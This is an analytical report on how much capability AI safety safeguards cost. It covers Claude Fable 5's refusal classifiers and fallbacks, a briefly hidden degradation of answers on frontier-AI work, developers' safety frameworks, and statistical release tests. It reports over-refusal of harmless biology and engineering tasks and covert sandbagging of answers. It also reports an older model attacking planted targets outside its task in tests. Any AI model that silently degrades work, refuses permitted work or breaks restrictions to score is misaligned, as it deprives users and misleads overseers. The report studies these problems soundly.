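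Averages over many fields also hide the problem. The same article reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions, yet counting refusals as failures lowered its score on the Vals Index, the company's overall measure, only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), which includes the fallback answers, reports that the model leads on law, finance and most programming tests and scores about 5 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the overall index. The same release would therefore be an improvement for a law firm but a loss for a biology laboratory.

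The frequency of fallback depends just as much on the work. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, recorded fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. The two figures are compatible because many of Anthropic's customers never ask about biology, while the index includes plenty of science. To estimate their own rate, users would need to run a sample of their own requests.

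Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separates the tasks Fable 5 handled alone from those where Opus 4.8 took over. The pass rate was 22.8% for the first group, 17.6% for the second, and 22.0% overall, compared with 24.0% overall for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. That doesn't quite fit the pass rates, which imply that Opus 4.8 took over on only about 15% of tasks. The figures may come from different sets of tasks.

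Separating the two groups took some work because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log and not in the answer. A tester who saved only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it did not want to hand over its secret questions. Anthropic required customers to let the company keep their prompts for 30 days to help detect misuse.

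DeepLearning.AI's article concludes that these safeguards have made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. A score without the classifiers describes a model the public cannot use, and a score with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them. A release decision still needs both scores, because the capability loss is the difference between them. Anthropic has both versions and can run that comparison on any benchmark. Outsiders depend on what Anthropic publishes, but they can at least record the date, the fallback setting and the number of blocked tasks.

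### The hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 launched with one more restriction, on work that could speed up the development of rival frontier models. It covered tasks such as building the systems that prepare pretraining data, connecting thousands of chips for a training run, and designing AI chips. The model still answered these requests, but less well, with no fallback and no notice. Anthropic's system card originally disclosed this in a paragraph that listed three methods: changing the user's prompt before the model received it, steering, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA. Anthropic has since rewritten that paragraph, but Willison (2026) and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quote the original.

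Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It justified them by arguing that a strong model could help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's without equally good safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but some people would break that rule, so the company wanted a technical barrier. It admitted it was unsure how serious the risk was.

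That argument supports restricting the work but does not explain why the restriction had to be secret. A plausible reason is that a determined user who sees a block knows to rephrase the request and try again, whereas one who receives a mediocre answer may assume the model isn't very good at the task. But honest users would make the same assumption. They might spend days on a flawed design, or conclude from a failed experiment that an idea doesn't work.

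The policy drew immediate criticism, which Goldman (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models and writes the Interconnects newsletter, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using the model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed to researchers who build AI tools for studying cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

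Anthropic wrote in its system card that the classifiers narrowly targeted frontier development and should not affect most AI research. If the classifiers were accurate, Neyshabur's cancer researchers would rarely have noticed them. But because the limits were hidden, nobody outside the company could check their accuracy, and a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether a classifier had wrongly flagged the request or the model had made an ordinary mistake. Howard's objection concerns who gets to use the model, so it would apply even if the classifiers never made an error.

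Anthropic changed the policy within a day. It told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in cybersecurity and biology, and give API customers a reason. By 11 June it had revised the system card to match. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the visibility but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals. The change resolved the complaint about secrecy but not the one about restricting competitors.

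Testers can count visible fallbacks and score them separately, but a hidden limit only lowers the score, so they can't tell the restricted model from a weaker one. Hidden limits can also do unintended damage. Anthropic reported that early prototypes of these limits caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model's output. The version it launched did not increase those signs compared with the unrestricted model, but the company published no benchmark scores showing how much ability the limits removed. Replacing the limits with fallback at least sets a rough minimum for performance, because the user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8.

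### From the July return to Fable 5.2

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models because of the Amazon researchers' report. The order barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off every customer. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

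Anthropic said the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This was a problem because the first version had caused almost no capability loss in routine coding, and the company's launch scores for SWE-bench no longer described the product. The gain in safety was probably modest, since Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed nothing beyond what weaker models could do. The company accepted some extra capability loss mainly to get the model back on sale. Safeguard updates need the same before-and-after tests as new models.

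On 7 August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced looser safeguards, which had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users would notice the change most on everyday questions, such as what lab results or symptoms mean. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that dual-use work such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

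An 85% cut in fallbacks probably recovered less than 85% of the lost capability. Opus 4.8 can explain a blood test well, so users lost little when such questions fell back to it. The remaining fallbacks are concentrated in advanced research, where the stronger model has a larger advantage.

The loss also depends on the fallback model. By September Anthropic had released Opus 5, a stronger model with looser cyber safeguards, and Vals AI used it as a fallback when testing Fable 5.1, the next version of Fable. In the formula above, a better fallback raises $F$ and so reduces the loss, even if the classifiers flag as many requests as before. On Vals AI's test of autonomous AI research, for example, Fable 5.1 scored 35.03% and Opus 5 scored 32.10%, so a user who fell back to Opus 5 would lose about 3 points on average.

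With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic changed the restrictions again to let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, as it did with Opus 5. It said that the classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. They were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Vals AI's Terminal-Bench result is consistent with a fall in false positives, with fallbacks in about 9% of runs compared with 21% in Anthropic's test of Fable 5, though the two tests used different set-ups.

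Other work was still badly affected. Vals AI also ran SRE Bench, named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Fallback occurred in 195 of 262 tasks (74%). The score was 22.90% with the fallback answers included and 10.69% with them counted as failures. From those figures, Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it completed alone (42%), but only 32 of the 195 tasks with a fallback were passed (16%). The blocked tasks may have been harder, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the safeguards. But investigating a broken server is ordinary engineering work, and in this test the customer usually didn't get the model they had chosen. Even on a legal research test, the score fell by about 1 point when Vals AI counted fallbacks as failures.

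A block can also come after the model has done much of the job. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, found that Fable 5.1 still refused many biology tasks, including harmless ones. On most of its benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the analysis had begun. In a typical case, the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a file in a format that biologists use for data on individual cells. When Fable 5.1 did answer, LatchBio rated its reasoning above Opus 5's. The company advised users to turn on fallback so as not to lose their progress. A count of refused tasks doesn't measure the lost time, which can range from a second for a refusal at the first step to an afternoon for one at the end.

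Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with one underlying model and strong cyber and biology safeguards on the public version. The company had also expanded its verification programmes, through which organisations doing beneficial work in security or biomedicine can apply to use Mythos. An approved laboratory should regain most of the capability lost to these safeguards, though it has to apply and wait. The remaining loss falls mainly on people who do legitimate work but have no organisation to vouch for them, such as a student of virology or a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software. Filtering and unlearning provide no similar way to restore capability to approved users.

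## What developers' safety frameworks say about lost capability

Developers use frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on severe risks, mainly to decide when a model needs safeguards. They give much less attention to how much ability the model may lose as a result. When Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in July 2026 and loosened its biology safeguards in August, its safety policy set no limit on how much ordinary work either set of safeguards could block.

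### Two different thresholds

A dangerous-capability threshold is the level of a hazardous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. A tolerance is the largest capability loss at which a developer will still release the safer version. With a tolerance of $t$ points, the release has to satisfy

$$S_{\text{ref}} - S_{\text{safe}} \le t.$$

Suppose tests show that a new model could help an amateur make a chemical weapon. The model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, so the developer adds a classifier, which lowers the model's score on ordinary chemistry questions by 3 points. The threshold determines that the model needs safeguards, but it doesn't set a limit on how many points they can take off the score. If the limit were 2 points, this classifier would exceed it. The model would still need safeguards, so the developer would have to build a better classifier or restrict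 the release.

Developers also talk about "acceptable" risk, meaning the danger that remains once the safeguards are in place. A model that refused every request would easily meet that standard.

### What triggers safeguards, and who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is at version 3.1, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is at version 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 2025, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI bases its approval decisions on reports about a model's capabilities and safeguards, which are covered separately.

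| Developer | Areas of danger | Example of a trigger | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | The model helps enough with major cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | "The appropriate governance function" |
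| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, loss of control | The model would contribute substantially to a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| OpenAI | Three areas, including biology and chemistry, and cybersecurity | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Based on the capability and safeguards reports |

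Some triggers include numbers, so developers do use figures in these documents when they think them useful. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

None of Anthropic's thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, and Fable 5's loss on Terminal-Bench came from cybersecurity classifiers. A tolerance that covered only the safeguards those thresholds require would therefore not have applied to that loss. A useful tolerance has to cover every safeguard in the product, whatever the reason for adding it.

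Anthropic's commitments used to be firmer. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, which resembles the usual argument about the alignment tax. The burden of safeguards therefore already affects how much protection Anthropic promises, even though the policy does not measure that burden.

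### How the frameworks treat benefits and costs

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that must explain whether its models' benefits justify their risks. A safeguard that made a model much less useful would reduce those benefits, so capability loss could affect this assessment, but Anthropic's policy does not require anyone to measure it. Anthropic also promises to make a serious effort to match a competitor's protection if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, though it might not delay a release to do so.

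Google weighs the drawbacks of mitigations more openly. It wants each mitigation to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation", and it applies this principle when it decides how strongly to protect a model's weights from theft. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it thinks the highest levels of security would probably slow innovation too much to be worthwhile. For a model that could do all the work of any of its AI research teams, it recommends exceptional security even if the drawbacks are substantial. These drawbacks mainly affect the people developing the models and would not show up in a benchmark score, but the same reasoning could apply to capability loss, with a larger loss acceptable where the danger is greater.

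Google also runs general benchmarks on new versions of a model to look for improvements. A large enough gain can lead to a new round of tests for dangerous capabilities, but the framework specifies no response to a drop in scores. Google may also count a high refusal rate as evidence that attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards, but it has no check for refusals of harmless requests. An over-cautious model could therefore look safer without anyone noticing how often it refuses them.

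Meta comes closest to collecting the data needed to measure capability loss. For each frontier model, it records the intended uses and expected benefits and chooses a group of comparable models. It plans to publish those models' results, including refusal tests, beside its own model's. Meta also typically runs its danger tests on a version without safety mitigations, which is the baseline such a measurement needs. Running ordinary benchmarks on both that version and the finished one would add little work. But the release decision depends on the remaining risk, and Meta's description of that step includes no minimum standard for ordinary performance.

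OpenAI accepted some loss of capability when it released GPT-6 Astra, but did not quantify it. Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two days before the September launch, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". They might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. If the monitor for unauthorised actions paused a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user might be able to review the action and continue. In the API, the task would stop. OpenAI promised to keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but set no deadline or maximum rate of false alarms.

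### What developers use instead of a limit

Neither Anthropic's policy nor Google's framework sets a numerical limit on lost general capability, and OpenAI gave none in its safety announcements for Astra. In practice, developers rely on judgment, comparisons with earlier models, measured false-alarm rates and special access for trusted users.

Judgment is the most flexible of these and the hardest for outsiders to check. Google acknowledges that its risk assessments will often be partly subjective. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticises OpenAI's sections on safeguards for generally not stating how much assurance the safeguards must provide. A tolerance for capability loss would also have to be paired with a required level of protection, because a developer can nearly always keep the loss small by choosing a weak safeguard.

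OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra responded more safely to unsafe requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless ones. These are the right two things to compare, but OpenAI gave no figures for this comparison, so the share of harmless requests refused could have fallen from 10% to 9% or from 2% to almost nothing. OpenAI did report that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. The same announcement gave no refusal rate for legitimate security requests, which someone defending a network would want to know.

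Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model did better on a set of tests that someone built. A claim that a model refuses less also rests on such tests. Comparing each model only with the last release also allows small losses to add up. If a rule lets each new model refuse 1 percentage point more of the harmless requests than the one before, the refusal rate can rise by 5 points over five releases without breaking the rule.

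False-alarm rates are more precise, but they need careful reading. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026), Anthropic researchers Zhang, Xia and colleagues had Claude check each conversation for misuse immediately after answering. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That 1% is a measured result, and the company has not promised to stay below it. Because the check runs after the user has received an answer, a false positive may waste a reviewer's time, whereas one from a blocking classifier would keep the user from getting the answer.

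The unit matters as much as the rate. Suppose a blocking classifier checks every action an AI agent takes and wrongly stops 0.1% of the harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a harmless task of 200 actions is

$$1-0.999^{200}\approx 18\%.$$

At 1% per action, the chance is about 87%. A limit of "1% false alarms" could therefore describe an excellent product or a nearly unusable one, depending on whether it applies to tasks or single actions. For agents, the rate per completed task is more useful.

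Special access reduces the loss only for the users who receive it. Anthropic's policy allows trusted users to be exempted from classifiers. The idea dates back at least to October 2024, when the company proposed adjusting safeguards for partners with a good reason and a trustworthy record, in plans that are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It also listed the balance between security and usefulness as a subject for further research. OpenAI similarly offers Astra's advanced security abilities through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's published hacking results for Astra, including a perfect score on the ExploitBench test, come from the Daybreak Blue version rather than the default one. OpenAI could run both versions on ordinary security work and publish the difference, as Anthropic could with Mythos and Fable.

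### Targets set beforehand and results reported afterwards

A target constrains a developer only if the developer sets it before seeing the result. The table separates targets from results, using figures and standards from Anthropic and OpenAI. The 20% figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the bug-bounty goal from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

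| Target or result | When | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first generation | Beforehand | Protection |
| Anthropic's own search for jailbreaks will match the combined efforts of its bug-bounty participants by 1 January 2027 | Beforehand | Protection |
| OpenAI staff should pause an internal activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false | Beforehand | Protection |
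| Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests | Afterwards | Protection |
| Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the internal work OpenAI monitors | Afterwards | Cost |
| Claude's self-assessment has a 1% false-positive rate | Afterwards | Cost |
| Fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback | Afterwards | Cost |

Developers set targets beforehand only for protection, and reported the capability or computing given up only afterwards. Those later figures are still useful. OpenAI's 20%, for example, is an alignment tax in Leike's sense, measured in computing instead of lower scores. But a developer that reports such a figure only afterwards can call almost any amount acceptable.

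The bug-bounty goal is a good model for a usability target. A bug bounty pays outsiders to find weaknesses, in this case ways around the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026, with a deadline and a way of judging success, and said it was only moderately confident of meeting it. It then compared its automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September, and declared the goal met on 6 October. Anthropic treats such goals as public aims on which it grades itself, not as hard commitments. It could set a similar goal for usability, such as reducing the share of legitimate security tasks that are blocked to a set level by a certain date.

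### Points earned by breaking rules

A model that respects restrictions can score lower than one that ignores them, and the developer should not count the whole difference as damage. Suppose a reference model completes 80 of 100 tasks, 5 of them by bypassing a restriction, while a safer model completes 72 and respects every restriction. The measured loss is 8 points, of which 5 are intended and 3 are unintended damage.

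OpenAI's tests for Astra suggest that the adjustment can matter. The company gave models very difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment and planted targets in the surrounding security systems, to see whether the models would attack those instead of doing the task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the planted targets in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. If an older model earned part of its score by cheating, comparing the newer model with it will exaggerate the newer model's loss of capability. Testers therefore need to check whether the older model solved the tasks legitimately, in addition to examining why the newer model failed.

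### The case for publishing a tolerance

The best reason to publish a tolerance in advance is that customers can then check whether the developer kept its promise. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers it knew were too broad, and OpenAI expected Astra to cause too much friction. Both said they would improve this. Anthropic cut its biology fallbacks substantially within two months, but customers could not know beforehand how much improvement to expect or when. With a published figure, they could have planned around the loss and held the company to that figure.

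Setting a tolerance for capability loss would also give developers a reason to look for better safeguards. The experiments on gradient projection and low-rank updates showed that two methods can make a model about equally safe while reducing its capability by very different amounts. A team with only a safety target can stop at the first method that meets it, but a team that must also keep the loss below 2 points has to keep looking until it finds a method that meets both requirements.

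Lost capability can also undermine safety, because a safeguard protects fewer people if customers leave for a less protected model. There is little evidence that they do, but Anthropic takes competition seriously enough to have rewritten its policy around it, so it would make sense to measure how much capability users lose to safeguards.

### Why a tolerance should not block a needed safeguard

The main objection is that a tolerance for lost capability could become a veto on the safeguard. A rule that dropped the safeguard whenever it lowered a programming test score by more than 2 points would wrongly treat that loss as comparable to the deaths a biological weapon could cause. Anyone who wanted a faster release could also easily argue against the safeguard by choosing the tests on which it lowers scores most, or by counting the loss of dangerous knowledge as damage.

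A strict limit on false alarms can weaken protection. A classifier flags a request when it looks suspicious enough to cross a set threshold. Unless the classifier improves, the developer can reduce false alarms only by raising the threshold, which also lets more attacks through. A strict enough limit would force Anthropic to give up the safety margin in Fable 5's classifiers.

After someone discovers a new jailbreak, the developer may need to install a crude fix the same day and refine it later. If a limit on capability loss delayed every urgent fix until the benchmarks were complete, the weakness would stay open in the meantime. In its own research, OpenAI similarly expects staff who are unsure whether a serious alert is real to stop the activity first.

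These objections are convincing against a veto, but they don't rule out a tolerance. The solution is to put the safety requirement first. Raj's rule for choosing a steering strength puts the loss budget first, which is reasonable for an optional improvement. For a safeguard that the model needs, the developer should choose the version $c$ with the smallest capability loss $L(c)$ among those that provide enough protection $P(c)$:

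$$\min_c L(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(c)\ge P_{\min}.$$

Suppose a developer can set a classifier to catch 90%, 97% or 99% of attacks, with capability losses of 1, 3 and 6 points. It requires the classifier to catch at least 95% and sets a limit of 2 points on capability loss. If the developer applied the loss limit first, it would choose the 90% setting, which doesn't meet the protection requirement. It would choose the 97% setting if it put protection first, and would then see that the loss exceeds its limit by 1 point.

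The developer can then improve the classifier, offer the model only to vetted users, or postpone the release. If a model already on sale needs an urgent fix, the developer can install the safeguard at once, disclose the excess loss and set a deadline for reducing it. Even a leading company can postpone a release. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

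## Setting and testing a release threshold

A developer that puts protection first still has to decide how much capability it can give up, and what evidence would show that a safer model has stayed within that limit. Both decisions are easy to bend once the results are in, so most of the work comes before the test:

1. Set the safety requirement as a number, together with the test that will measure it.
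2. List the kinds of work that users depend on, and set a tolerance for each from the harm a loss would do.
3. Choose the reference model, the test questions, the acceptable chance of a wrong release and the response to an unclear result.
4. Develop the safer model on other questions, then pick one version and stop changing it.
5. Run that version and the reference model on the test questions.
6. Release the safer version only if it meets the safety requirement and every tolerance.

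Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, recommend much the same order for any model update. If the new version fails, their procedure keeps the old one in service. When the update is a safety intervention, the old version may be the dangerous one, so the developer can fall back on it only if it also meets the safety requirement.

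### Fixing the safety requirement

A fixed requirement keeps the developer from accepting more risk in exchange for capability. Consider again the classifier that catches 97% of attacks with a capability loss of 3 points, or 90% with a loss of 1. Suppose the developer scored each setting by subtracting four times its capability loss from the percentage of attacks it catches. The 97% setting would score 85 and the 90% setting 86, although the latter lets through more than three times as many attacks. The weight of four determines how many more successful attacks the developer will accept to preserve a point of capability, and anyone who wants a faster release can argue for a larger weight. A fixed requirement of 95% would rule out the 90% setting regardless of the weight.

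The safety test also has a margin of error. If the requirement is that fewer than 5% of attacks succeed, and 40 of 1,000 test attacks succeed, the measured rate is 4%. But the true rate could plausibly be just over 5%, so the developer has not yet shown that the model meets the requirement.

### Choosing a tolerance

Drug regulators face a similar problem when a new treatment may work slightly less well than the old one but has some other advantage. Statisticians call the largest acceptable shortfall the non-inferiority margin. The European Medicines Agency expects researchers to justify this margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and its current guideline has no rule that covers every case. A draft replacement, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), was open for comment until 31 May 2026.

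For a language model, the harm from a capability loss is roughly

$$\text{harm} = N \times L \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks of one kind, $L$ the loss as a fraction and $h$ the harm from one extra failure. The developer decides how much harm it can accept and solves for $L$. Suppose users ask a model for 2 million pieces of code and 100,000 medical answers a week. A 1-point loss means 20,000 more pieces of faulty code. If the users' own tests catch most of these at a cost of five minutes each, that is about 1,700 hours of work. The same loss means 1,000 more wrong medical answers, and a wrong dose can injure someone. This developer might accept a loss of 2 points on code but only half a point on medicine.

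*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a study of software that detects network intrusions, also converts costs into accuracy points. Its margin includes the cost of deploying an update but not the cost of training it, because rejecting the update can't recover the training cost. Having spent three months on a safer model is therefore no reason for a developer to accept a larger capability loss from it.

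A minimum score is a poor substitute for a tolerance, which limits how far a model's score may fall below the reference model's. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) explains each release threshold for a marketing assistant. The assistant had to keep track of context in at least 90% of long research conversations, because users nearly always notice when it doesn't. It had to complete only 80% of tasks, to leave room for new features. It usually completed 92% to 95%, so its score could have fallen by 12 points and still passed. A tolerance would have caught a drop of that size.

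### The non-inferiority test

There are three ways to compare a measured loss $\hat L$ with a tolerance $t$, and only one of them gives good evidence that the true loss is acceptable. Zhang, Wu and Qian distinguish them as follows, where SE is the standard error:

| Rule | Release if |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | $\hat L \le t$ |
| No detected harm | $\hat L - 1.645\,\text{SE} \le t$ |
| Non-inferiority | $\hat L + 1.645\,\text{SE} \le t$ |

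The 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, in which 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the true value. The left side of the non-inferiority rule is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss. A model whose true loss equals the tolerance will pass the rule and be released about 5% of the time, and less often if the loss is larger.

A worse test makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass. A developer could get almost any model through by testing it on very few questions, because the standard error would be huge. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the true loss is four times the tolerance and the standard error is twice the tolerance. The model would pass the no-detected-harm rule 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1% of the time.

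They also simulated a model with 32 kinds of task and 512 examples of each. The model had improved on 31 kinds, but on the remaining one its true loss was 2.2 points, which exceeded the tolerance of 2. The point-estimate rule released it in 41% of trials and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%. The no-detected-harm rule, adjusted in the usual way to avoid false alarms across 32 tests, released it in 99.7%. A developer that announces its tests found "no significant loss" is relying on this last rule.

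### The same loss on a large and a small benchmark

Take a tolerance of 1 point and an intervention that turns 2.5% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. The measured loss is 0.5 points. The paired standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.025+0.02-0.005^2}{n}}\approx\frac{0.212}{\sqrt n}.$$

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error (points) | Upper bound on the loss (points) | Result |
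|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.18 | 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.18 ≈ 0.8 | Pass |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 1.51 | 0.5 + 1.645 × 1.51 ≈ 3.0 | Unsettled |

The model passes on MMLU, and it would also pass with the stricter 97.5% bound, about 0.85 points, that the European Medicines Agency uses for drugs. The loss is still real, since its lower bound is 0.2 points. Kübler and colleagues recommend a test for any loss at all, which would detect this one. They used it to detect a drop of only 0.3 points in one model. A large enough test can detect any loss, so a developer can't use statistical significance alone to decide whether a loss is acceptable.

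On GPQA Diamond, about five answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, a net loss of one. With this many changed answers, the safer model would have to beat the reference model by three questions to pass, so even a harmless intervention would usually fail.

The developer can calculate in advance how many questions the test needs. If the true loss is 0.5 points and the answers change at the same rate, the model would have a 50% chance of passing a test with about 4,900 questions. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 15,000 questions. On MMLU, the chance would be about 87%.

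It also helps to run the reference model twice and compare the results. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong, and different software or hardware raised this to as much as 2.8%. This alone moved one benchmark score by half a point. A developer with a 1-point tolerance should therefore run both versions of its model on the same equipment.

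### When the result settles nothing

Bhardwaj argues that tests of AI agents need a third verdict beside pass and fail, "inconclusive", for when there is too little evidence. The developer shouldn't treat that verdict as a pass, or raise the tolerance to 3 points because GPQA Diamond can't be used to test a smaller one. The developer needs more questions, but even the full GPQA set of 448 would only lower the upper bound to about 2.1 points at the same rates. The developer would therefore have to write new questions in the field or find another large test of the same skills.

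Adding questions and repeating the ordinary test after each batch causes a different problem. Every look gives the model another chance to pass by luck, so the risk of a wrong release rises above 5%. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, avoid this with a method based on betting. In its simplest form, the developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and updates it after each question:

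- If both versions are right or both are wrong, multiply the stake by 1.001.
- If only the safer version is right, multiply it by 1.101.
- If only the reference model is right, multiply it by 0.901.

If the true loss is exactly 1 point, the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair. If the loss is larger, the bet loses money on average. In either case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check after every question and declare a pass when it does, with at most a 5% risk of passing the model wrongly. With a true loss of 0.5 points, this typically takes about 11,000 questions.

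Zhou and colleagues test whether performance has improved, worsened or stayed within tolerance, using a method that reduces the number of answers people have to check. A language model first judges all the answers, and the method then picks which ones to send to people. A standard approach mostly sends those the judge marked with low confidence. In their experiments, that approach needed more human labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, because it rarely checked confident judgements and so had to allow for one of them being badly wrong. Their method checks confident judgements more often and needed fewer labels overall.

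If the developer changes a model after it fails, the next test needs new questions. Otherwise the developer can tune the model to the questions it failed.

### Testing several versions

Developers usually make many versions of a safer model, with different data, learning rates or steering strengths. If they test all of them on the same questions and release any that passes, one will eventually pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 versions whose losses were all slightly above the tolerance, and at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of versions cut this to 3.0%. Developers can instead use separate questions to choose one version, then test only that one at the full 5% error rate.

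Selection can also inflate the reference model's score, because a model chosen for scoring highest on a set of questions was probably slightly lucky on them. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, point out that reusing those questions to test an update makes the update look worse than it is, so false approvals become less likely. They prove that a paired test remains valid in this situation if the developer decided how to make the update before seeing the scores. Reuse also requires fewer new evaluations, because the reference model's answers already exist. With 256 new evaluations, a developer can compare the two models on 256 old questions but only 128 new ones.

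Their proof covers tests of whether an update improves accuracy, but not tests with a tolerance. The bias also matters more when the tolerance is small. In their experiments it was between 1.07 and 1.75 points, enough to use up a 1-point tolerance. If the developer used the questions to choose the *safer* version, luck inflates that version's score and hides part of the loss, so the developer has to test it on new questions.

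### Many tests at once

If the developer sets a tolerance for each kind of work, the safer model has to pass several tests. If it must pass all of them, the developer can run each one at the full 5% error rate. A model with an unacceptable loss exceeds the tolerance for at least one kind of work, so it can be released only if the test for that work wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues note that this holds even if the tests are related.

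This protection also causes some good models to fail. Suppose a model loses 0.5 points in each of 12 areas, and each area has a test as large as MMLU with a 1-point tolerance. The model passes any one test 87% of the time, but if the tests are independent, it passes all 12 only about 20% of the time. Each test would need about 29,000 questions for the model to pass all 12 90% of the time. A model could also pass while losing nearly a full point in every area, so Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate limit on the average loss.

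The 5% guarantee applies only to losses that one of the tests measures directly. Often a benchmark is an indirect sign of whether a model is good enough, and several benchmarks can miss the same fault. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates the consequences for a team with 500 checkpoints (saved versions of a model), of which 10 are good enough to release. The team runs 12 benchmarks, each of which passes a flawed checkpoint 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time.

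| Correlation between tests | Tests a checkpoint must pass | Good checkpoints kept | Expected false releases | Share of released checkpoints that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | All 12 | 62% | 0.4 | 94% |
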